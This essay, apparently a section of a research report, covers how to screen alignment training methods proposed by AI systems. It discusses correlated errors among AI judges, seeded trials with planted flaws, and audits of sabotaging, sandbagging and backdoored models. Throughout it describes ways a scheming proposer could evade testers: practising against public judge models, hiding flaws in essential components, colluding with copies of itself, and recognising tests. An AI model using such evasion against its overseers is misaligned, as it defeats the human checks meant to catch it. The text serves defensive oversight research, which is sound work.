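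### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a model from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time if they chose at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 such questions from one leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

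Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger, so most of it must come from something else. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs.

Shared errors also affect how models mark one another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge, without an answer key, the written answers that 39 models gave to difficult exam questions. The researchers measured the similarity of each pair of models by how much their mistakes overlapped beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

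In one example, a large Qwen model acting as judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time. But the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. A tester that resembles the produced model may be similarly lenient about faults they share.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, even when the models come from different developers. They caution that their results are correlational and can't show that similarity itself causes the leniency.

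The 2026 studies use stronger models and express the problem as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

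By the same measure, human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. This suggests people are more independent of one another than models are, but the comparison favours people because the correct answer was defined as the majority choice of 100 people.

In the most recent study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two replies was better, using 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right between 91% and 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the models were right only 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60.

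Choosing frontier models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between judges, which averaged 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Mixing levels of ability reduced it much more, to 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier ones, the number of effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8.

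More independence didn't always produce better verdicts. On the 400 pairs, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, while a vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, because the weak judges could outvote the strong ones. A screen can instead reject a method whenever one tester finds a failure and a person confirms it, however many other testers passed it. Weak testers can then catch failures that others miss without outvoting them, though people will have more false alarms to check.

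How large a correlation looks depends on what it is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may fail together because some questions are hard, rather than because they share a peculiar blind spot. Kohli adjusted for difficulty and found that it explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. Hossain and colleagues made a similar adjustment, which left the correlation between frontier models almost unchanged on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other.

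Testers should therefore measure whether judges are independent instead of assuming that judges from different companies are, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also recommends. They can have each candidate judge assess the same few hundred transcripts, compare the results with verdicts that people have checked, and see which judges make the same errors.

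These studies mostly measure how models grade answers, but a tester also has to invent tests. Kohli cites 2025 work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests, within and across model families. "Think of a way to catch a dishonest model" is an open-ended request, so models from different companies may well invent many of the same tests.

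### Three testers with the same blind spot

Suppose three testers examine 100 bad methods, and each misses 20. If their misses are independent, fewer than one method should get past all three.

Now suppose 12 of the bad methods have a flaw that none of the testers recognises, and each tester also misses eight of the other 88, independently of the other testers. Each still misses 20 in all, but 12 bad methods now get past all three. The correlation between the testers' misses is about 0.55, close to what Hossain and colleagues measured for the three frontier judges.

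The table assumes that half of all methods are good, that good methods always pass, and that a method must satisfy every tester.

| Who tests | Bad methods that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a passing method is good |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 20 | 83% |
| Three testers with a shared blind spot | 12 | 89% |
| Those three and a weak tester without the blind spot | 6 | 94% |
| Three independent testers | Fewer than 1 | 99% |

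The weak tester in the third row misses half of all bad methods, so on its own it is much worse than any of the other three. It is still more useful than a fourth strong tester with the usual blind spot, because even a hundred more of those would leave the 12 methods undetected and the chance at 89%.

A tester who treats the three passes as independent will report 99% when the right figure is 89%. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about this mistake when developers combine many pieces of evidence into one judgement about whether a model is safe. In their example, an AI system writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. Treating the papers as independent makes scheming look unlikely, but they may all rely on the same theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong, even if nobody made an error in any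 of them.

Such papers can provide only limited evidence, however many there are, and the same is true of foreseen tests. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers would then be just as favourable for a scheming model, their combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 10.

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors to three sources. AIs doing research may share weights, training data or the reward model that trained them. Human reviewers share biases. Everybody in a field tends to use the same methods and concepts. Using another company's model partly addresses the first source but does little about the other two.

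Measuring all the correlations and correcting for them would help, but Bowkis and colleagues think this will be hard. Three or more results can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. For example, if you toss two fair coins and note whether they match, you can't infer either coin's result from the other or from whether they match, but you can work out any one of these three facts from the other two. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed models can't do that becomes unreliable at once.

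In experiments, Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. So a low average correlation doesn't prove that a panel is reliable.

AI systems can also produce far more research than people can, which leaves more hidden connections to find. Developers could ask an AI to select the few papers that matter most, but then they would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where analysts draw a network that shows which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. A tester can do a simpler version by listing, for each test, who wrote it, which model scored it, and what must be true for the result to be meaningful. The list would show, for example, when ten tests all depend on one judge and so aren't independent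 evidence.

Chen and colleagues reply that their own setting is safer than the one Bowkis and colleagues describe. The first version of their paper said that an objective benchmark decides whether a repair works, "not a fallible human". The later version says more cautiously that the researchers fixed the benchmarks beforehand instead of relying on open-ended judgement. The later wording is better because fallible people chose the benchmarks and AI judges scored some of them. Fixing the tests in advance stops anyone from adjusting the standard afterwards, but it doesn't make errors in the tests independent of one another.

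### What a second expert adds

The theorems on forecasting showed that an ignorant expert can pass a broad class of tests if nobody else is forecasting. Two papers from 2008 showed that this changes when a second expert knows the truth. One was by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, the other by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart.

A calibration test can't distinguish a forecaster who is always right from one who says 50% every day. Suppose a coin toss each night decides whether it rains the next day, and only the first forecaster can see the coin.

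Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare how much probability each forecaster gave to the weather that actually occurred. After ten days, the informed forecaster, who could see the coin, had given that weather a probability of 1, and the ignorant forecaster had given it 1 in 1,024, so the comparison clearly favours the informed forecaster.

This also works for other kinds of weather. Whatever an ignorant forecaster does, there is at most a one in 20 chance that it ever gives the actual weather 20 times as much probability as the true forecast does. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that the comparison will very probably pick the informed expert unless the other forecaster was close to the truth on all but a limited number of days. When tested alone, the ignorant forecaster could pass by averaging over its uncertainty, but its averaged forecasts lose to those of an informed rival.

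Feinberg and Stewart check each expert's forecasts separately on the days when the other expert made a particular forecast. It rained every day that the informed expert said 100%, but the ignorant expert had said 50% for those days and therefore fails. An expert who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass whatever the others say, because those probabilities stay correct on any set of days chosen before the weather is known. Ignorant experts fail for all but a set of possible processes that is small in a technical sense.

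Both results require an expert who knows the truth and reports it. If neither forecaster can see the coin, both say 50%, and each passes when checked against the other. Comparing two ignorant experts can only show which guessed better. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter test that several ignorant experts can't reliably pass together, but some experts who know the truth fail it too.

Collusion is just as damaging. If the informed forecaster chooses to repeat the ignorant one's 50%, comparing their forecasts won't expose the ignorance. Two copies of a scheming model might collude this way without communicating, because each could predict the other's answer.

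A tester can check a training method by comparing its own predictions with the proposer's. Suppose the proposer predicts that the trained model will give in to pressure on 2% of a set of medical questions, and an independent tester predicts 30%. They run ten of the questions, and the model gives in on three. That result is about 320 times as likely under the tester's prediction as under the proposer's. Disagreements like this show where to test next, even if neither side is a perfect expert. But if both predict 2% because neither has thought of the situation that causes trouble, there is no disagreement to follow up.

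### Where separation stops helping

A separate tester may still be predictable. Many AI testers run on models that anyone can pay to use, so a proposer with internet access could practice against the same model before submitting its method. Testers should not announce which model they use, and should change it from time to time. This doesn't help much against a proposer that already knows the standard tests in the literature.

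The tester may also be less capable than the proposer or the model that the proposed method produces. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves and overrate less accurate ones. A judge that believes a wrong answer marks the right answer wrong and accepts the same mistake from a model. A weak judge could therefore reject good methods as well as pass bad ones.

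Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues showing that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction for the judge's bias can reduce the number of answers people must check by more than half. A measurement that would need 1,000 human verdicts without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

This is in tension with the finding that weaker models make more independent errors. The sensible compromise is to have weak testers check simple facts, such as whether the model ran the command it says it ran. Judging whether a long piece of research is subtly misleading needs the strongest model available, with people checking a sample of its verdicts.

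Separating the proposer from the tester does not by itself stop the produced model from recognising a test. A separate judge who looks for mentions of a test will still miss a model that recognises the test without mentioning it.

A model may recognise an outside tester's tests even more easily than the developer's. OpenAI's simulations of real use were convincing because they started from real conversations and, for agents, real code and records of real tools. Outside testers who have to invent this material will probably produce more artificial tests. Developers who want an independent test that the model can't easily recognise therefore have to give outside testers access to realistic material, under whatever privacy rules apply, and let them decide how to use it.

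## Measuring the screen with deliberately flawed methods, and adding evidence that is not a test score

A tester who has screened only real proposals can't tell how often bad methods pass, because a bad method that passed looks like a success. To find out, someone has to submit methods they know to be bad and count how many pass.

### Running a seeded trial

A team that takes no part in the testing writes the flawed methods. One such method might use training data that leaves the model honest about everything except its own mistakes. The team also supplies good methods written in the same style, and someone outside both groups shuffles the two sets and keeps a record of which methods are flawed. The testers treat each method as a real proposal. They train a model with it, run the battery of tests, and accept or reject the method without knowing how many are flawed.

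A deliberately flawed method helps measure the screen only if its flaw makes the resulting model misbehave, since testers are right to accept a method whose model behaves well. The team planting the flawed methods should therefore first show that the model misbehaves. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a trial in which a language model looked for flaws that researchers had planted in medical prediction models. The researchers replaced one flaw after finding that it had almost no effect.

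They also nearly revealed the answers, because the error message for a failed query exposed the layer of code that added the planted flaw. They noticed this in a review before the first run. In a trial of training methods, a file date or folder name could also reveal a planted flaw.

The trial needs good methods too, because a battery that rejects everything would catch every flawed method. The best choices are methods that have already held up in use, including a few that look odd. If each method takes about 30 minutes on one GPU, as in the AAR study, training 60 models takes about 30 GPU-hours. Large models would need far more.

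### What 30 rejections prove

Suppose the battery rejects all 30 flawed methods it is tested on. If each flawed method passes independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such methods would pass. If 90% of good methods pass, a good method is then at least about nine times as likely to pass as a flawed one, so a pass is enough to raise a method's chance of being good from 50% to 90%.

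The table applies the same reasoning to other results, again assuming that 90% of good methods pass.

| Flawed methods submitted | Number that passed | 95% upper bound on the pass rate | Lowest likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 22% | 4.1 |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 15% | 6.1 |
| 30 | 3 | 24% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 30 |

The pass rate of good methods is also an estimate. If 27 of 30 good methods pass, the true rate could be as low as 76%, so a cautious tester would use a ratio of 8 instead of 9.5.

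The bound also assumes that the flaws are independent. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review, lost one of its results after a correction for related cases, according to its title. Suppose the 30 flawed methods are six ideas with five variants each, and the results of variants of the same idea have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for effective votes then gives 30 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or the equivalent of 10 independent methods. The upper bound rises to 26% and the ratio falls to 3.5.

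Large flaws are easier to catch than small ones. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) simulated audits that look for the kinds of question on which a language model makes more errors than usual. The model's usual error rate was 40%. In two of the three set-ups, the audit reliably confirmed a planted pattern (in about 80% of simulations) only when the pattern raised the error rate by about 36 percentage points. Testers who plant only glaring flaws will therefore think their battery is better than it is. They should plant flaws of several sizes and report the catch rate for each.

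If a flaw gets through, the testers will want to improve the battery. They will then need new flaws to measure the improved version, because they fitted it to the old ones.

### A proposer more capable than the seeding team

The 10% bound applies only to flaws like the ones the team planted. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) points out that planting faults requires already knowing which faults to plant. Suppose the real proposer can find flaws that the team couldn't, and 60% of its bad methods pass. The ratio is then 1.5, and a pass raises the chance that a method is good from 50% to only 60%, while the testers still believe it is 90%. Planting 1,000 flaws instead of 30 would make them more confident in the incorrect 90% figure.

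The flaws in an AI's methods may also differ in kind from those that people would plant. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs that do research to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones and that reviewers may miss even if the mistakes are easy to correct. In their example, an agent puts a test for scheming in a file named scheming_test.py, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

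If the proposer is more capable than the team writing the deliberately flawed methods, testers can partly compensate by giving the team advantages that the proposer lacks. The team could read the whole test battery, including the hidden tests, and revise a flawed method each time the battery catches it. If the team still can't get a flawed method past the battery, a more capable proposer without those advantages may also fail, though nobody knows how much extra capability the advantages offset.

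The team can also have an AI system write flawed methods. The proposer is an obvious choice, but a scheming proposer could hold back its best ideas, so catching every flaw it writes should not reassure the testers. However, if many of its flawed methods pass, the test battery is weak whatever the proposer's motives.

### What blind trials have found

Researchers have run several blind trials to test how well people and AI systems audit finished models with planted misbehaviour. Auditing finished models is a large part of what a screen does.

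In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit its reward and to conceal this objective. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. This is encouraging, but all four teams examined the same model, so the trial provides very little evidence about how many other flaws would go undetected.

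Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the audits that Anthropic runs before it releases a model in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident about each saboteur.

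The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left those examples out of its overall reports on the other two saboteurs. Average scores didn't reveal these two either, because the benign versions also misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. People who run a screen should also read those transcripts, even when the averages look good.

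Treutlein and colleagues stress that their saboteurs were overt, since nobody had trained them to hide from an audit. The sample was also tiny, and catching all three saboteurs is consistent with missing up to 63% of them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder trial run by the UK AI Security Institute. For each game, a red team built five models, some of which sandbagged on tests of ability, and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. In a practice game, the red team made only a token effort, and the blue team, with 40 person-hours, mostly succeeded but missed one sandbagger.

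In the final game, the red team tried to win by giving benign models odd behaviors that made them look suspicious. The blue team spent 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labeled all three benign models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, while random guessing would average 2.5. Testing the blue team only on the practice models would have greatly overestimated its ability. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models from two games are too few to estimate a detection rate.

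AuditBench has enough models to show how much the catch rate depends on how a flaw was trained into a model. Sheshadri and colleagues took 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, and trained each into a model in four ways, producing 56 models. An AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each one and offered up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

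Averaged across its tools, the investigator had a correct guess among its answers in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from examples and had been trained more strongly not to confess. If a screen relied on this investigator alone and never rejected a good method, a good method would be about 2 times as likely to pass as one with the easiest kind of flaw, and about 1.3 times as likely as one with the hardest.

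Research is also hard to audit. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors were little better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research, with an AUROC of 0.59 (guessing scores 0.5).

### Limiting what the proposer may submit

Better test batteries can't solve the whole problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be found with any practical amount of querying. Testers therefore also need evidence a method can't produce just by fitting the tests.

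One source of such evidence is a limit on what a proposal may contain. Suppose the rules allow only 100 possible methods, and each bad one has at most a one in 10,000 chance of passing a hidden test. The chance that any bad method passes is then at most 1%, however cleverly the proposer searched. If the proposer may submit any program, the number of possible methods is practically unlimited, and this calculation no longer gives a useful bound.

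Limiting the complexity of methods may reduce their scores only slightly. Chen and colleagues had a model rate the complexity of every method their agents proposed, and complexity rose over the run for all ten alignment failures. More complex methods scored higher overall, but mainly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed.

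Testers can also accept only training data and choose the training procedure themselves. Chen and colleagues did this when Claude Sonnet 5 trained the early version of Opus 4.8, though their aim was to keep experiments cheap and fast. The winning data came from simple templates and public datasets. One person could read all 2,400 examples in 40 hours, at a minute each. Accepting only data may reduce performance, because Chen and colleagues found in a separate test that the training objective mattered more than the data.

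*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer data-only proposals. If a hidden trigger reaches the model only through the labels in its training data, the training procedure is itself a way to learn the trigger. Someone with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore reconstruct the trigger. The proof doesn't cover inputs an attacker has designed around a secret. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, so it doesn't help a tester notice that a trigger exists.

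Reading the data can't rule out every problem either. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a model that is instructed to be obsessed with cats but writes only lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found a similar effect with paraphrases of ordinary text. The preference for dolphins in the model trained on the paraphrases rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference.

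How far this generalises is uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from pairs of models with the same origin, and the title of the first paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Testers should still check which model wrote the data and what instructions it had. In the AAR study, 74% of the methods used text written by the model they were training, so the writer and the trained model had the same origin.

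The proposer must know these limits to follow them, and it can search for a bad method within them. For example, a very simple dataset can teach a model to refuse almost everything. The tester should also generate the random numbers for the training run, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor in some simple kinds of model by tampering with those numbers alone.

### Explanations and predictions that people can check

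A tester can require the proposer to explain why a method should work, in enough detail that further experiments can test the explanation. For example, if the AAR study's winning deception method worked because it paired true and false statements, training on the same statements without the pairing should work much less well.

A proposer can foresee which explanations reviewers find convincing and write one that has little to do with its method, so the tester should run the experiments the explanation suggests and not just judge whether it sounds plausible. Bowkis and colleagues add that solutions for very advanced AI may depend on arguments that people can't follow. If so, a tester who insists on a mechanism that people can check will reject some good methods, which is reasonable while simpler methods are available.

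The AAR agents had to describe each method's mechanism before they saw any results, but they didn't have to make predictions. A tester could ask the proposer to predict the size of the improvement, the side effects, and the situations where the method won't help. Suppose a proposer that understands its method predicts the improvement correctly 80% of the time, and one that doesn't is right 10% of the time. A correct prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of understanding.

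However, understanding a method doesn't make it good. A scheming proposer may understand its method perfectly and predict everything correctly except the flaw it wants to hide. The predictions are more useful against a score optimiser that has found a method that works on the tests but doesn't know why. Even then, the proposer can run the experiment in private and report the result as a prediction. The tester can prevent this by asking for predictions about a starting model the proposer has never had access to.

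### Removing parts of the method

If a method has several parts, the tester can remove one part at a time and train a model with the rest. If the score stays the same without the part that was supposed to make the method work, the explanation of why it works is wrong. The tester should leave out of the final version any part that contributes nothing, since it might do harm that the tests don't measure.

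These comparisons need repeated runs. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their research system, rather than parts of a training method, to see what helped the agents reduce sycophancy. Without the shared forum the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, and without the literature review it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was run only once, so Chen and colleagues call the results only suggestive. The two starting scores also differ by 6.1 percentage points, about as much as the score fell without the forum. For a method with five parts, three runs without each part would take 15 extra training runs.

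A proposer that expects this check can build the flaw into the part that produces the improvement. Removing that part would lower the score, so the tester would keep it. The tester can instead replace the part with one that should do the same job, such as new training examples that independent people have written from the same description. If the explanation is correct, the replacement should work about as well. It would also be unlikely to contain the same flaw, unless the flaw was in the description.

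### Examining the model's internals

Testers who train the produced model have its weights from before and after training, so they can look for changes that don't show in its answers. Anthropic reports that simple probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect when models with a planted backdoor were about to misbehave. Anthropic has also trained language models to answer questions about their own internal activity in plain language. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which simple tools recovered the subject of a model's recent training from its activity. A tester could check whether that subject matches what the proposer said the method would teach.

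In AuditBench, such tools helped only with some models. On the easiest models, they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% with ordinary conversation to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The best tool overall had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. It succeeded 58% of the time without using the internals.

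Part of the problem was that the investigator made poor use of the evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The tool showed internal activity related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator, or a person, might have connected that activity to the cheating.

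A proposer can read about published tools and try them on its own models before it submits anything. If it submits only methods in which those tools find no flaws, a clean result from them is weak evidence that a method is sound. Testers should keep at least one tool private and include it in the seeded trial to measure how often it misses a flaw and how often it flags a good method.
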